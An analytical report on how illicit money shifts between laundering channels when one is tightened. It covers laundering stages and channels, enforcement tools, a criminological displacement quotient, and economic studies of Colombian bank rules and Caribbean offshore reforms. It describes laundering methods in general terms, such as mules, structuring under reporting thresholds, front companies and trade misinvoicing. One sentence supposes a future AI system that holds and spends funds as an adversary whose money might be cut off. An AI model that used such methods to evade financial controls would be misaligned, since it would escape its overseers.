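# Displacement of illicit finance between channels when one channel is tightened

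## How illicit money moves and how its channels are tightened

Illicit finance covers money that comes from crime, pays for crime or has an owner under sanctions. A channel is a way to move, store or disguise this money, such as bank transfers, cash, informal brokers, trade in goods, companies and property, or cryptocurrency. Governments tighten a channel when they make it more expensive, slower or riskier for people handling illicit money, for example by making banks check who their customers are. Displacement occurs when illicit money moves to another channel because the first one was tightened.

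The value of a control depends on how much of the illicit money shifts to other channels. Customer checks that keep drug money out of banks achieve a good deal if they leave traffickers poorer, but not much if the traffickers move the same money by lorry instead. Telling these outcomes apart requires some knowledge of what the channels do and who polices them.

### What illicit users want from a channel

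Illicit users look for four services: a legal-looking origin for their money, conversion into something they can spend, movement, and storage between the crime and the spending. The European Commission's *Frequently asked questions* covers the first three in its definition of money laundering, which is disguising the source of criminal money, changing its form, or moving it somewhere it will attract less attention. AMLP Forum's *UNODC releases report examining the hawala service* lists storage alongside transfer among the uses criminals make of informal money brokers.

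Few channels provide all four. A suitcase of banknotes moves and stores value, and its owner can spend it in small amounts almost anywhere, but it provides no legitimate explanation for where the money came from. Putting the money through a restaurant's till can provide that explanation but doesn't get it across a border. Illicit users therefore use several channels in sequence.

*Money laundering*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), divides money laundering into placement (separating the funds from the crime), layering (disguising the trail) and integration (making the money available from an apparently legitimate source). For example, a trafficking group in the United States may have a week's takings in small notes. Couriers first drive or fly around to collect the cash and bring it to one point in a city or region, which the US Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering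 Risk Assessment* describes as slow and labour-intensive. For placement, "money mules", people who handle money on someone else's behalf, pay the cash into bank accounts in other people's names. They may keep each deposit under $10,000, because the bank must report cash transactions above that sum. For layering, the account holders send the money to a shell company, which has no real business, as payment for services that nobody performed, and the company wires it on through other banks. For integration, the group's leader draws a salary from a company at the end of the chain, or buys a house through it, and can show paperwork for the money.

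Real cases are often less orderly. UNODC notes that stages can merge, repeat or drop out, and in a case like this one it counts the mules' deposits and the payment to the shell company as a single stage. One trafficker in the US state of Georgia skipped most of the sequence. She bought five homes, and the US Treasury reports that for three of them the buyers brought bulk cash directly to the transaction.

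### The main channels

Banks attract illicit money because a disguised payment is hard to spot among so many legitimate ones. US commercial banks and credit unions held about $27 trillion in assets in December 2025, according to the US Treasury. Money services businesses, such as remittance firms, currency exchangers and cheque cashers, offer similar transfers with more flexible identity checks.

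Cash is immediate, accepted nearly everywhere and relatively anonymous, but it is bulky and somebody has to carry it. Four flight attendants who pleaded guilty in New York in 2024 had taken drug money through a security lane for airline crew. According to the complaint, the defendants in the case smuggled about $8 million to the Dominican Republic.

Hawala is a way of transferring money through brokers. One broker takes in money, a partner elsewhere pays out the same value, and the two settle the debt later. *The role of Hawala and other similar service providers in money laundering*, a report by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets the global standard on illicit finance, identifies settlement outside the banks as the feature that distinguishes these brokers from other money transmitters. Hawala appeals mostly to people with innocent purposes, such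 as migrants sending wages home, who like its efficiency, anonymity and lack of a paper trail. *What is Hawala?*, a US Treasury explainer, observes that criminals like it for the same reasons.

Trade-based laundering moves value through trade in goods. The launderer buys goods with dirty money and ships them abroad for resale, or misstates the price, quantity or kind of goods on an invoice so that one side of the deal overpays the other. In September 2025 US authorities charged two California men whose company had exported more than $611 million of electronics since 2019. Investigators believe criminal proceeds funded nearly all of those exports.

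Unlike a shell company, a front company sells real goods or services, and it passes off illicit money as part of its revenue. Businesses that take a lot of cash suit this best because they deposit it in large amounts. A Florida man who owned a grocery store and a restaurant told undercover agents that he would deposit their money gradually, at about $5,000 a day. Property can hold large sums and later produce rent or sale proceeds that look like ordinary income. The US Treasury estimates that buyers make 20 to 30 per cent of US home purchases without a mortgage, so no lender examines where that money came from.

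Cryptocurrency can cross borders in minutes without a bank. Many illicit users prefer stablecoins, tokens whose value is tied to an ordinary currency, and some use mixers, services that pool many people's deposits to hide which deposit funded which withdrawal. To buy most things, they still need an off-ramp, an exchange or broker that turns the tokens into ordinary money or goods. The US Treasury judges that criminals launder far less through digital assets than through conventional money, with exceptions such as ransomware, which depends entirely on digital assets.

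Professional launderers sell combinations of these channels. The US Treasury assesses that the dominant ones today are Chinese networks, which serve two sets of customers. Their mules collect drug cash in American cities. The broker then sells those dollars to Chinese citizens who want money abroad despite China's currency controls, and who pay renminbi into the broker's account in China. Some networks have recently begun exchanging the dollars for stablecoins instead, partly to avoid large transfers between Chinese bank accounts that might look like capital flight. Displacement of this kind changes a later step while the cash collection stays the same, and it could easily go undetected in a count of how much money each channel carries.

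### Money that only has to arrive

The drug group has to make dirty money look clean. Terrorist financing often starts with lawful money, such as income from a business, donations to a charity or a supporter's wages, which becomes illicit because of where it is going. UNODC calls laundering circular, since the money usually returns to the person who generated it, and terrorist financing linear. The US government's terrorist-financing assessment of March 2026, as summarised in Global Sanctions' *US Treasury publishes risk assessments on Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing* (2026), reports that supporters in the United States continue to send funds abroad.

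Sanctioned money can also come from legal sources. In an indictment unsealed in June 2025, US prosecutors alleged that a Russian citizen had used his cryptocurrency company, Evita, to move more than $500 million of foreign payments through American banks and exchanges. Many of his customers kept their funds at sanctioned Russian banks. They sent him cryptocurrency, and he allegedly hid the source and purpose of the payments that followed. Sanctions evaders with legally earned money still have to hide who is paying and what they are buying, but they don't need to invent a legal origin for the money.

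Displacement should be easier for users who only need to move and convert money, because they can choose among more channels than those who also need a plausible history for it. Small sums widen the choice further. In their research review *Money Laundering*, Levi and Reuter (2006) argue that modern terrorists need little money and that financial controls are unlikely to cut off their funding, though the controls may yield useful intelligence. A sanctioned state buying weapons parts, however, needs a channel through which its suppliers are willing and able to take payment.

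### How authorities tighten a channel

Private firms do most of the daily work of controlling money laundering. In *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences* (2020), the criminologist Michael Levi describes how governments turned bankers, and later accountants, lawyers, estate agents and even car dealers, into "unpaid agents of the state".

The basic duty of banks, remittance firms and cryptocurrency exchanges is to identify anyone who opens an account. Since 2018, a US rule has also required many financial institutions to identify the real owners of companies that become customers. Criminals use mules with false passports and companies with nominal owners to evade these checks.

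The same firms must monitor their customers' activity and report anything suspicious to a government agency, which in the United States is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Banks also report cash transactions above $10,000, and the same threshold applies to travellers declaring cash at the border and to shops and other businesses reporting cash payments. A report does not stop a payment, but it makes the channel riskier and may lead the bank to close the account. The US Treasury reports that when a bank warns a mule for a Chinese network that an account may close, the mule quickly deposits more cash, knowing that the bank will pay out the balance by cheque.

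Cash limits cap what a person may deposit or spend. Governments or central banks set them, and banks or merchants apply them. Mexico, for instance, restricts deposits of US dollars. The law firm briefing *FinCEN issues advisory highlighting nexus between Chinese money laundering networks* (Paul, Weiss) describes one way around this restriction. A network takes a cartel's dollars in the United States and credits the cartel's Mexican account almost at once, so the dollars don't need to cross the border or be deposited in a Mexican bank.

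Sanctions forbid people and firms under a government's authority to deal with named persons, companies or countries. They apply to payments in any channel, but in practice they depend on banks, exchanges and traders to recognise the sanctioned names. In October 2025 the US Treasury's sanctions office, acting with Britain, sanctioned 146 targets linked to the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate whose chairman US prosecutors accuse of running forced-labour scam compounds. FinCEN can similarly shut a foreign institution out of the American financial system, and did so that month to Huione Group, another Cambodian business, which it accused of laundering at least $4 billion.

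Seizures take money already in a channel. Police and customs officers seize banknotes, and prosecutors go to court to take houses, bank balances and cryptocurrency. In the Prince Group case, the US Department of Justice filed for forfeiture of about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion, in the largest forfeiture action in the department's history.

Withdrawing a licence removes the intermediary. Bank supervisors can close a bank, and licensing authorities can revoke the licences of remittance firms, exchanges or hawala brokers. Regulators can also narrow a licence without revoking it. For example, registered hawala providers in the United Arab Emirates are allowed to offer only limited services. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Global risks of Hawala activity* notes that brokers based elsewhere may face no such restriction.

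All these measures are strictest for banks and looser for businesses further removed from banking. American lawyers and accountants have no comprehensive anti-laundering duties, and most sellers of luxury goods need only report large cash payments. Trade is regulated even more loosely. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Trade-based money laundering* (2020) described a concern that holding traders to the standards of financial firms would be very costly and very difficult to organise. If illicit money does move when a channel is tightened, these less regulated sectors are the places to look for it.

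### The Financial Action Task Force and the migration claim

The rules are similar across countries largely because of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Governments created it in 1989, and its Recommendations are the recognised global standard against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. FATF does not enforce the rules itself, but it and its regional sister bodies send assessors to nearly every jurisdiction at least once a decade, and it publishes a blacklist and a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Levi explains that grey-listing hurts a country because foreign banks become reluctant to open accounts or process payments for it.

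The best-known official statement of displacement comes from FATF's 2006 study of trade-based laundering, which found that trade was becoming more attractive to launderers as controls tightened on the financial system and on cash smuggling. The wording here follows a later study by the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG), which restated the finding. In September 2026, FATF (2026) reported a growing role for hawala and underground banking, with some schemes laundering more than €500 million within a few months.

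The claim is plausible, and officials who investigate these cases are well placed to notice such shifts. But it identifies only the direction of the shift, not its size. Levi and Reuter wrote in the same year as FATF's study that, apart from anecdotes, nobody knew how the controls had affected laundering methods or prices. Growth in a channel is also weak evidence of displacement, since hawala or cryptocurrency can grow for reasons unrelated to pressure on banks.

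The amount of money displaced matters most to anyone relying on resource denial, which means weakening an adversary by cutting off what it needs, in this case money and the ability to pay. The adversary might be a cartel, a state under sanctions or, in the future, an AI system that can hold and spend funds. If it can reroute everything quickly and cheaply, closing a channel achieves almost nothing. Complete rerouting can still hurt the adversary if the new route is slow or a broker keeps a fifth of the money.

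Global totals are little help in judging whether tightening a channel works. UNODC's *Illicit money* (2011) estimated that around $1.6 trillion was laundered in 2009 and that authorities seized or froze under 1 per cent of illicit flows. Levi calls such worldwide figures "facts by repetition" and finds no sign that anyone uses them as a baseline for judging policy. If the seizure figure is even roughly right, confiscation directly removes very little, and the case for tightening depends on its effect on the money that authorities don't seize or freeze. Assessing a particular measure therefore means asking how much of that money moves to another channel, how much the move costs its owner, and how much stops flowing.

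## What displacement means and how it is measured

Displacement means that tightening one channel caused money to move into another, and that the money would otherwise have stayed in the first. Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without the tightening, so they have to estimate it, usually from places or channels that the measure did not affect.

### Changes that look like displacement

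Suppose a government makes banks check their customers more carefully. Over the next year, suspicious deposits fall and police find more drug cash in lorries. Some of that cash may be money that would otherwise have been deposited in banks, but four other things could explain at least part of the change.

An increase in cash carried by lorry after new rules take effect does not by itself show displacement, because drug sales may have grown and traffickers would then have moved more cash anyway. After police closed a street-corner marijuana market in Newport News, Virginia, people mistakenly claimed that the dealing had moved to another market. According to *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the other market was smaller, sold heroin, and had none of the old marijuana dealers.

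After banks introduce new checks, deposits may fall partly because traffickers are storing their cash. A trafficker who doesn't yet know how the checks work can hold his cash for a few months, then return to the banks or find another route. A study that ends during those months will capture the fall in deposits but miss any later return to the banks or move to another route.

Other deposits may have disappeared without moving to another channel. Police may have seized the money, a courier may have stolen it, or the trafficker may have sold fewer drugs because laundering had become too expensive. The authorities would welcome most of these outcomes, but in the banks' figures they look the same as money that moved.

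Finally, the police may have started searching more lorries. Seizures depend on both how hard officers look and how much cash is on the road. Governments that tighten banking often warn officers to watch other channels, so detection can improve just when displacement would appear.

### Six types, applied to money

Criminologists sort displacement by what the offender changes. All six of their types have some equivalent in illicit finance.

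| What changes | Street crime | Illicit money |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A burglar moves to the next estate | A trafficker deposits cash in another town or country |
| Time | A thief waits until the patrol has gone | A launderer holds money until scrutiny eases |
| Target | A burglar picks a house without an alarm | A launderer picks a bank with weaker checks |
| Method | A burglar uses the front door after a gate closes the back alley | A broker replaces bank transfers with hawala |
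| Offence | A burglar takes up shoplifting | A trafficker takes up illegal gold mining |
| Offender | A new dealer takes an arrested dealer's corner | A new broker takes an arrested broker's clients |

A switch between channels is mainly a change of method, often combined with a change of place. If police arrest a hawala broker and his clients go to his cousin, the offender has changed but the channel carries as much money as before. A change of offence alters how offenders earn the money as well as how they move it.

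Economists have found signs of both place and method displacement. In *Dark Banking*, Aldama-Navarrete found that cartel activity in Mexico raised local bank deposits, and that money flowed into US bank branches along the border after Mexicans elected a "law-and-order" government. On method displacement, VoxChina's *Cash in the Darkness* describes research linking night-time cash withdrawals in China to crime. The night-time share of withdrawals fell during anti-crime campaigns and rose after the authorities banned cryptocurrencies. One would expect that rise if criminals had gone back to cash, but measuring the displacement would also require knowing how much illicit money had left cryptocurrency.

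Criminologists call displacement benign when the replacement does less harm than the original. Moving drug money from banks into a slow and expensive channel could be benign in this sense, but moving it to brokers whom investigators cannot see might do more harm than leaving it in the banks.

### The displaced share

The displaced share measures how much of the money leaving a tightened channel turns up in others:

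displaced share = rise in other channels caused by the tightening ÷ fall in the tightened channel

A hypothetical trafficking group sends all its takings, $100 million a year, through banks. New checks cut this to $40 million, and the group sends $45 million through couriers and informal brokers instead. The displaced share is the $45 million divided by the $60 million that left the banks, or 75 per cent. The group now moves $85 million in total, 15 per cent less than before. An official looking only at banks would see a fall of 60 per cent, four times the actual fall.

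The group also pays higher fees in the other channels. Suppose launderers keep 5 per cent of the money moved through the banks and 12 per cent of the money moved through the other channels. Before the tightening, the group had $95 million to spend. Afterwards it has $38 million from the banks and $39.6 million from the other channels, a total of $77.6 million, or about 18 per cent less. Of the $17.4 million it lost, $14.25 million is due to money that no longer moves and $3.15 million to higher fees.

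Fees matter more as the displaced share rises. If the group had rerouted the whole $60 million at 12 per cent, it would have lost only about 4 per cent of its usable money. But if the new brokers had charged more than 34 per cent, complete displacement would have hurt it more than the partial displacement in the example. Judging how badly a measure hurt a group therefore requires both the displaced share and the laundering fee.

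In practice, the figures in the ratio rarely reflect displacement alone. Suppose the recorded flow through other channels rises by $63 million, of which $10 million comes from growing drug sales and $8 million is existing flow revealed by better detection. Dividing 63 by 60 gives a displaced share of 105 per cent, which makes the new checks look useless.

Counting the same money twice has a similar effect. If a courier carries the $45 million abroad and a front company passes it off as revenue, adding the courier's cash to the company's false revenue gives $90 million. To avoid this, a researcher has to count the money at a single step, such as when it leaves the street or crosses the border.

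The share is negative when illicit use falls in the other channels too. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing attributes it to deterrence, when offenders don't know how far the new risk extends, and discouragement, when they think the reward no longer justifies the effort. A trafficker whose bank closes his account might similarly suspect that the police are also watching his hawala broker, and stop using both the bank and the broker.

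### Bowers and Johnson's quotient

Criminologists had a way to estimate such a ratio for neighbourhoods before anyone did it for money. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, proposed the weighted displacement quotient, or WDQ. It compares crime in three areas before and after a measure. The response area gets the measure, such as extra patrols. The buffer area is nearby, where displaced offenders would probably go. The control area resembles the response area but should be out of reach of any effect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives the formula as:

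WDQ = (Da/Ca − Db/Cb) ÷ (Ra/Ca − Rb/Cb)

R, D and C are the crime counts in the response, buffer and control areas, with b for before and a for after. Dividing by the control count removes changes that affected the whole city. The denominator is the change in the response area relative to the control area, and it is negative if the intervention worked. The numerator is the same calculation for the buffer area, and it is positive if crime there rose relative to the control area.

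A WDQ below zero indicates displacement, and one above zero indicates diffusion of benefits. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains that a value between zero and −1 means displacement has undone part of the gain but the measure still helped. A value below −1 means displacement has erased the gain, and a value above 1 means the buffer area gained more than the area that got the measure.

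The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* works through a project in which crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the response area and from 178 to 157 in the buffer area, while rising from 308 to 318 in the control area. If the response and buffer areas had followed the control area's trend, they would have had about 214 and 184 crimes. The project thus prevented about 104 crimes in the response area and 27 in the buffer area, or 131 in all. The same counts give a WDQ of about 0.26, because the reduction in the buffer area was roughly a quarter of that in the response area.

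The displaced share is the WDQ with its sign reversed. Suppose a country's banks carry $100 million of illicit money before a tightening and $40 million after it, while the other channels go from $50 million to $95 million. If a control channel stays flat, the WDQ is −0.75 and the displaced share is 75 per cent. If the control channel instead grew by 10 per cent, the banks would have carried $110 million and the other channels $55 million without the tightening. Measured against those figures, the banks' flow fell by $70 million and the other channels' rose by $40 million, so the displaced share is only 57 per cent, even though the recorded illicit flows are the same.

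Bowers and Johnson argued that displacement can be attributed to a crime prevention measure only if crime fell in the area it targeted. The same condition should apply to illicit finance. If illicit deposits did not fall, growth in hawala must have some other cause. Supporting FATF's claim that launderers moved to trade, for instance, would require measuring a fall in illicit funds in the channels they left.

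Good controls are hard to find in studies of illicit money. In neighbourhood studies, researchers can use distance to keep the intervention from affecting the control area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 51* recommends placing the control area beyond the buffer area or choosing somewhere similar but well separated. The intervention will look less effective than it was if its benefits spread into the control area, and more effective if displaced crime does. Distance provides much less protection with illicit money, which can cross a country in an afternoon.

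The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises analysts to have a specific reason for expecting crime to move to the buffer area they pick. Researchers studying illicit finance should likewise name the receiving channel in advance. With half a dozen channels to choose from, one will usually be growing, and a researcher who picks it afterwards can find displacement in almost any case.

The WDQ also does not measure scale, so moving 75 crimes out of 100 gives the same ratio as moving three out of four. Wheeler (2020), in *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights*, discusses a later alternative, the weighted displacement difference, which estimates how many crimes a measure prevented. Analysts can then weight those crimes by the harm they do. The equivalent for money would be to estimate the dollar change in each channel and subtract the fees, as in the calculation of the group's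 usable money.

### What studies of crime have found

In the standard review, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) examined 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding to commit without trying to change the offender's character. Of the 574 observations of whether crime had moved, 26 per cent showed displacement and 27 per cent showed diffusion of benefits. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare spatial side effects with the direct effect. In these, displacement to other places tended to offset only part of the direct reduction in crime.

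The 26 per cent measures how often displacement appeared, not how much crime moved each time. The coding was also generous. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers noted whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, many of the evaluations had weak designs, and most gave no way to compare the side effects with the gains.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also publishes a breakdown by type, which is less reassuring about illicit finance. The counts in the breakdown add up to 572.

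| Type | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |

Displacement and diffusion were about equally common overall only because nearly half the observations concern place, where diffusion was much more common. In the other 300 observations, displacement appeared 84 times and diffusion 52 times. A change of method is the closest match to a change of channel, and researchers had looked for it only 49 times. These are small numbers from uneven studies, so they don't show that displacement by method is common, but they weaken the overall result as evidence that money probably won't move to another channel.

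Later reviews have mostly confirmed the finding about place. Pooled results from police operations against crime hot spots suggest a small benefit to the surrounding streets, and studies of larger areas show no significant overall displacement or spread of benefits. The Center also describes an evaluation of the New Deal for Communities, a British regeneration programme, which tested 383 buffer zones and found that benefits had spread to 23 per cent of them and crime had been displaced to 2 per cent. These studies offer little evidence on whether offenders change their methods, which researchers still rarely measure.

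### Whether the findings carry over to money

When their usual method is blocked, burglars and launderers both have to find an alternative, learn how it works and decide whether it is worth the trouble. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing points out that even highly motivated offenders need time to do this, so crime falls at least for a while. Offenders also tend to stick with methods and places they know, and rivals may keep newcomers out of their territory. A drug trafficker who has relied on one corrupt bank manager for years may not know anyone who can move money using false invoices for scrap metal.

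Two of the cases in the Center's guide are also financial, or close to it. Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud with new identification procedures, and there was no sign that the fraudsters had moved to other crimes one might have expected. When New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, robberies there fell without an apparent rise in bank robberies or other robberies. The Swedish measure is especially relevant because it was an identity check, which governments also use against money laundering.

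But a cheque fraudster who gives up loses only the chance of future income. A trafficker with $5 million in a warehouse already has the money, and every week he keeps it there he risks losing it to the police or to thieves. He could spend some of it as cash, but he has a strong reason to find another route for the rest. Quitting is more realistic when he is deciding whether to buy the next shipment. Tighter controls could therefore reduce future crime even if traffickers still find another route for almost all the money they already have.

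According to the Center, displacement is also more likely among career criminals and people who offend for money, and launderers and their clients are usually both. Unfamiliarity with other channels is less of an obstacle when they can hire professional brokers. A trafficker who doesn't understand trade invoices can hire a broker who does, and who makes a living by knowing which channels still work.

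Displacement of illicit finance is also harder to measure than displacement of street crime. The Center warns that researchers can miss displacement when offenders move to another jurisdiction or to crimes that are difficult to detect. This is a caveat for research on street crime, but much of laundering consists of moving money between jurisdictions and hiding it. When a burglar moves to the next street, the new victim usually notices, while an extra $1 million in a hawala network may go unnoticed.

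Criminology offers a strong case against assuming that all blocked crime moves elsewhere. But its estimates of how much moves come mostly from studies of thefts and assaults in nearby streets, and I would not use them to predict what traffickers will do with a large sum of cash.

### Colombia's bank rules, seen from one side

*Drug money and bank lending* (Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, 2026) studies one of the few cases in which researchers have measured money leaving a tightened channel. In July 2008 Colombia's financial regulator ordered financial institutions to build systems to identify customers, check them against international lists and report suspicious transactions. Each institution had to design its own system, and the rule had little effect until early 2010. In the first quarter of that year, prosecutors received more than twice as many laundering cases as in the quarter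 before.

The economists could not see which deposits were drug money, so they compared municipalities. As a measure of exposure to the drug trade, they used the cocaine that the authorities had seized in each municipality between 1999 and 2007. They then followed bank deposits every quarter from 2006 to 2014. If the rule was keeping drug money out of banks, deposit growth should have slowed most where the seizures had been largest. In words, the equation in a draft of the paper by Slutzky and colleagues is:

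annual deposit growth = municipality effect + quarter effect + β × (exposure × enforcement) + error

The municipality effect accounts for lasting differences between municipalities, and the quarter effect accounts for nationwide shocks. Enforcement equals zero before 2010 and one from 2010 on, so β measures the additional change in exposed municipalities once banks began to apply the rule seriously.

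In the draft, deposit growth slowed by 1.2 percentage points a year for each standard deviation of exposure. Deposits had been growing by 9.5 per cent a year, so growth slowed by about an eighth. The paper calls this a "12.4% decrease", which a reader might mistake for a fall in deposits themselves. The result held when the economists counted only seizures by the national military, which they considered less open to local corruption than the police. They also reassigned exposure among municipalities at random 1,000 times to check that the pattern was unlikely to be a coincidence.

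The slowdown appeared about 18 months after the regulator issued the rule, so an evaluation that stopped at the end of 2009 would have found no effect. The delay also gave launderers time to arrange alternatives, although deposit data can't show whether they did.

Lending figures support the view that money left the affected banks. Banks that drew more of their deposits from drug-trafficking areas cut lending elsewhere in the country, relative to other banks. If their customers had only switched branches, these banks would have had just as much to lend. The cuts hurt small firms that borrowed from the affected banks. For each standard deviation of indirect exposure, these firms' sales fell by 9.3 per cent more.

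The money could still have gone to other banks in quieter towns. Because those towns were the comparison group, a rise in their deposits would have made the rule look more effective than it was. To test for this, Slutzky and colleagues looked at money that Colombian residents held in Guernsey, Jersey, the Isle of Man, Luxembourg and Switzerland, which they classed as high-risk for laundering. They reasoned that launderers who had only changed towns would still send money abroad. Holdings there fell by about 37 per cent relative to holdings in lower-risk countries, and they concluded that laundering had declined and not just moved elsewhere in Colombia.

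This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence against a simple move between Colombian banks. Foreign governments were pressing Switzerland and other secretive financial centres over tax evasion in the same years, which could have driven out Colombian money unconnected to drugs. More importantly, the test covers only money held abroad through the financial system. If traffickers kept cash in a warehouse or sold gold through a front company, the offshore figures would look the same as if the traffickers had never earned the money.

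Laundering cases reaching prosecutors fell sharply in 2011, and Slutzky and colleagues suggest that launderers may have moved to other mechanisms, such as illegal gold mining. They cite a government report that 63 per cent of the mining sector was operating illegally in 2011, up from 36 per cent a decade earlier. But most of that decade came before the bank rule, and gold prices rose steeply over the same period, so illegal mining may well have grown for other reasons. The percentages also don't measure how much drug money the sector absorbed.

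The Colombian data therefore give a lower estimate of the displaced share but no useful upper one, and they are consistent with a share near zero or near 100 per cent. Narrowing that range requires data on the receiving channel as well, so research on the Caribbean has looked at front companies and property. Public blockchains are useful for the same reason, because investigators can sometimes follow the same money from one service to the next.

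## From offshore accounts to front companies and property

In 2009 Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and other Caribbean financial centres began to enforce stricter rules against money laundering. Over the next few years, the American counties with the most financial ties to these islands gained businesses faster than comparable counties did. *Unintended Consequences of Anti-Money-Laundering Regulations* (Colella, Maskus and Peri, 2026) concludes that criminals who had been laundering money offshore switched to front companies at home.

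The study covers both the tightened channel and the receiving one, which Slutzky and colleagues could not do with Colombian bank deposits. But it measures them in counts, not money. The same three economists set out their model and checks at length in an earlier draft, *Unintended Consequences of Money-Laundering Regulations* (2024).

### How a launderer divides his money

The model in the draft starts with a criminal who has a fixed amount of dirty money and two ways to clean it. For each dollar he sends offshore, he gets back a share α as clean money (75 cents if α is 0.75), and the rest pays for hiding the money's origin. Stricter rules in the offshore centre reduce α.

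The criminal can also spend his dirty money on a front company. It pays for setting up the business, its staff and its supplies, and he keeps what the customers pay. The model assumes that competition drives profits to zero, so a restaurant that costs $1 million a year to run takes in $1 million. The criminal makes no profit from selling meals, but he has exchanged $1 million of dirty money for $1 million of clean money.

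Criminals who own front companies risk having them confiscated. Colella and colleagues assume that the chance of losing a front equals the share of local firms that are fronts, so a criminal loses one front in ten if a tenth of local firms are fronts. Peri illustrates the intuition in CU Boulder's *Research sheds light on unintended consequences of money laundering regulations*. He explains that a launderer who bought every restaurant in Boulder would probably attract an audit, while one who bought a few restaurants, some florists and some car dealerships would be safer.

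The criminal chooses how much to put into fronts so as to end up with the most clean money:

clean money = α × (E − z) + (1 − M/N) × (revenue of all M fronts)

E is all his dirty money, z is the part he spends on fronts, M is the number of fronts, and N is the total number of firms.

A simplified case shows how the choice works. Suppose the number of legitimate firms stays fixed at n. Each new front makes confiscation more likely for all the fronts he already owns, so the clean money from an extra dollar spent on fronts keeps falling. It works out as (n/N)². He stops when the last dollar returns exactly what it would have returned offshore, which is when (n/N)² = α. Since n/N is the share of legitimate firms, the share of fronts is:

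M/N = 1 − √α

If stricter rules cut α from 0.75 to 0.65, the share of businesses that are fronts rises from 13.4 to 19.4 per cent. In a town with 1,000 legitimate businesses, the criminal would run about 240 fronts instead of about 155.

He is still much worse off. If he has $500 million a year to launder and each business costs $1 million a year, he ends up with about $393 million in clean money before the tightening and about $363 million after it. If he had left the money where it was, he would have had about $358 million. Every dollar that leaves the offshore accounts reappears in a front company, so the displaced share is 100 per cent, but rerouting saves him only about $4 million of the $35 million he would otherwise have lost. Most of his money is still offshore, at the worse rate, and the money he moves goes into increasingly risky fronts.

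Colella and colleagues let the number of legitimate firms vary. They also assume that the criminal ignores his own effect on the total number of firms, so the share of fronts is (1 − α)/2, which rises from 12.5 to 17.5 per cent in the same example. The new fronts compete with legitimate businesses and may drive some of them out, so the total number of firms grows by a smaller percentage than the number of fronts. In the simplified town, the total rises by 7 per cent and the number of fronts by 55 per cent.

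The economists need this result because nobody can count front companies separately from the other businesses in official statistics. If the model is right, the number of fronts grows by at least the same percentage as the number of all businesses.

The shares are only illustrations, since they depend on a convenient assumption about confiscation and on there being a single large criminal. A more serious limitation for measuring displacement is that E never changes. Money that leaves the offshore accounts can only go into fronts, so the displaced share is 100 per cent by assumption and the model cannot be used to estimate it. Colella and colleagues defend keeping E fixed by arguing that recent laundering controls don't seem to have affected the demand for drugs. But traffickers can sell the same amount of drugs and still hoard their cash or lose more of it to the police.

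### Leaked records and American counties

The Caribbean Financial Action Task Force, a regional sister body of FATF, assessed its members' controls on money laundering between 2008 and 2015, and the members then changed their laws and their supervision of banks. To find out when the rules became tighter, Colella and colleagues read its reports on seven jurisdictions: Anguilla, the Bahamas, Barbados, Bermuda, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. They scored each jurisdiction on 49 recommendations, from 0 for non-compliant to 3 for compliant, and converted the total into a percentage. Bermuda's score ranged from 43 to 96 per cent over the period.

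The study uses 2009 as the turning point because Bermuda and the Cayman Islands began to enforce their new rules robustly that year. These two jurisdictions accounted for 94 per cent of the American links in the data.

The links come from records of offshore companies and trusts that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists had published from four sets of leaked files, including the Panama Papers and the Paradise Papers. The economists counted a link whenever the records connected an American address to an entity in one of the seven jurisdictions. For example, a Florida resident who owned a company in the British Virgin Islands would give her county one link. The average county had about 12 links, but many had none, and Manhattan had the most, with more than 5,000.

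A county's exposure is the logarithm of one plus the number of links it had formed by 2004. Because the count stops at 2004, the reform couldn't affect it. Because of the logarithm, a county's first ten links raise its exposure far more than ten extra links would in Manhattan. A county without links scores 0, one with ten links scores 2.4, and the standard deviation is 1.2.

The economists then followed the counties from 2005 to 2015 with an event study, which estimates a separate effect for every year before and after a change. In words, the equation is:

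outcome = county effect + state-by-year effect + controls + β for that year × exposure + error

The outcome is the logarithm of either the number of offshore links or the number of business establishments. An establishment is a single place of business, such as one shop in a chain. The county effect works like the municipality effect in the Colombian study. The state-by-year effect removes anything that affected a whole state in a given year, so the study compares more exposed counties with less exposed counties in the same state. The controls cover population, income and spending, and let counties with different incomes and unemployment rates in 2004 follow different paths afterwards. Each β is the difference in the outcome associated with exposure, relative to 2008. If the reform caused the changes, β should be near zero before 2009 and move away from it afterwards.

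In the draft's main estimates, links and businesses followed similar paths in more and less exposed counties before 2009. After that, the more exposed counties lost links and gained businesses relative to the less exposed ones. Averaged over the years after the reform, a county with one standard deviation more exposure lost about 3 per cent of its links and gained about 0.6 per cent more establishments. The effect on businesses grew gradually, from about 0.2 per cent per unit of exposure in 2009 to 0.6 per cent in 2013.

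Dividing the effect on businesses by the effect on links gives an elasticity of about −0.2, so a 1 per cent fall in links goes with a 0.2 per cent rise in businesses. This calculation assumes that the reform affected the number of businesses only by cutting offshore links. When Colella and colleagues compared links and businesses directly, without using the reform, they found no relationship. Their case therefore depends on nothing else having changed the number of businesses in the exposed counties after 2009.

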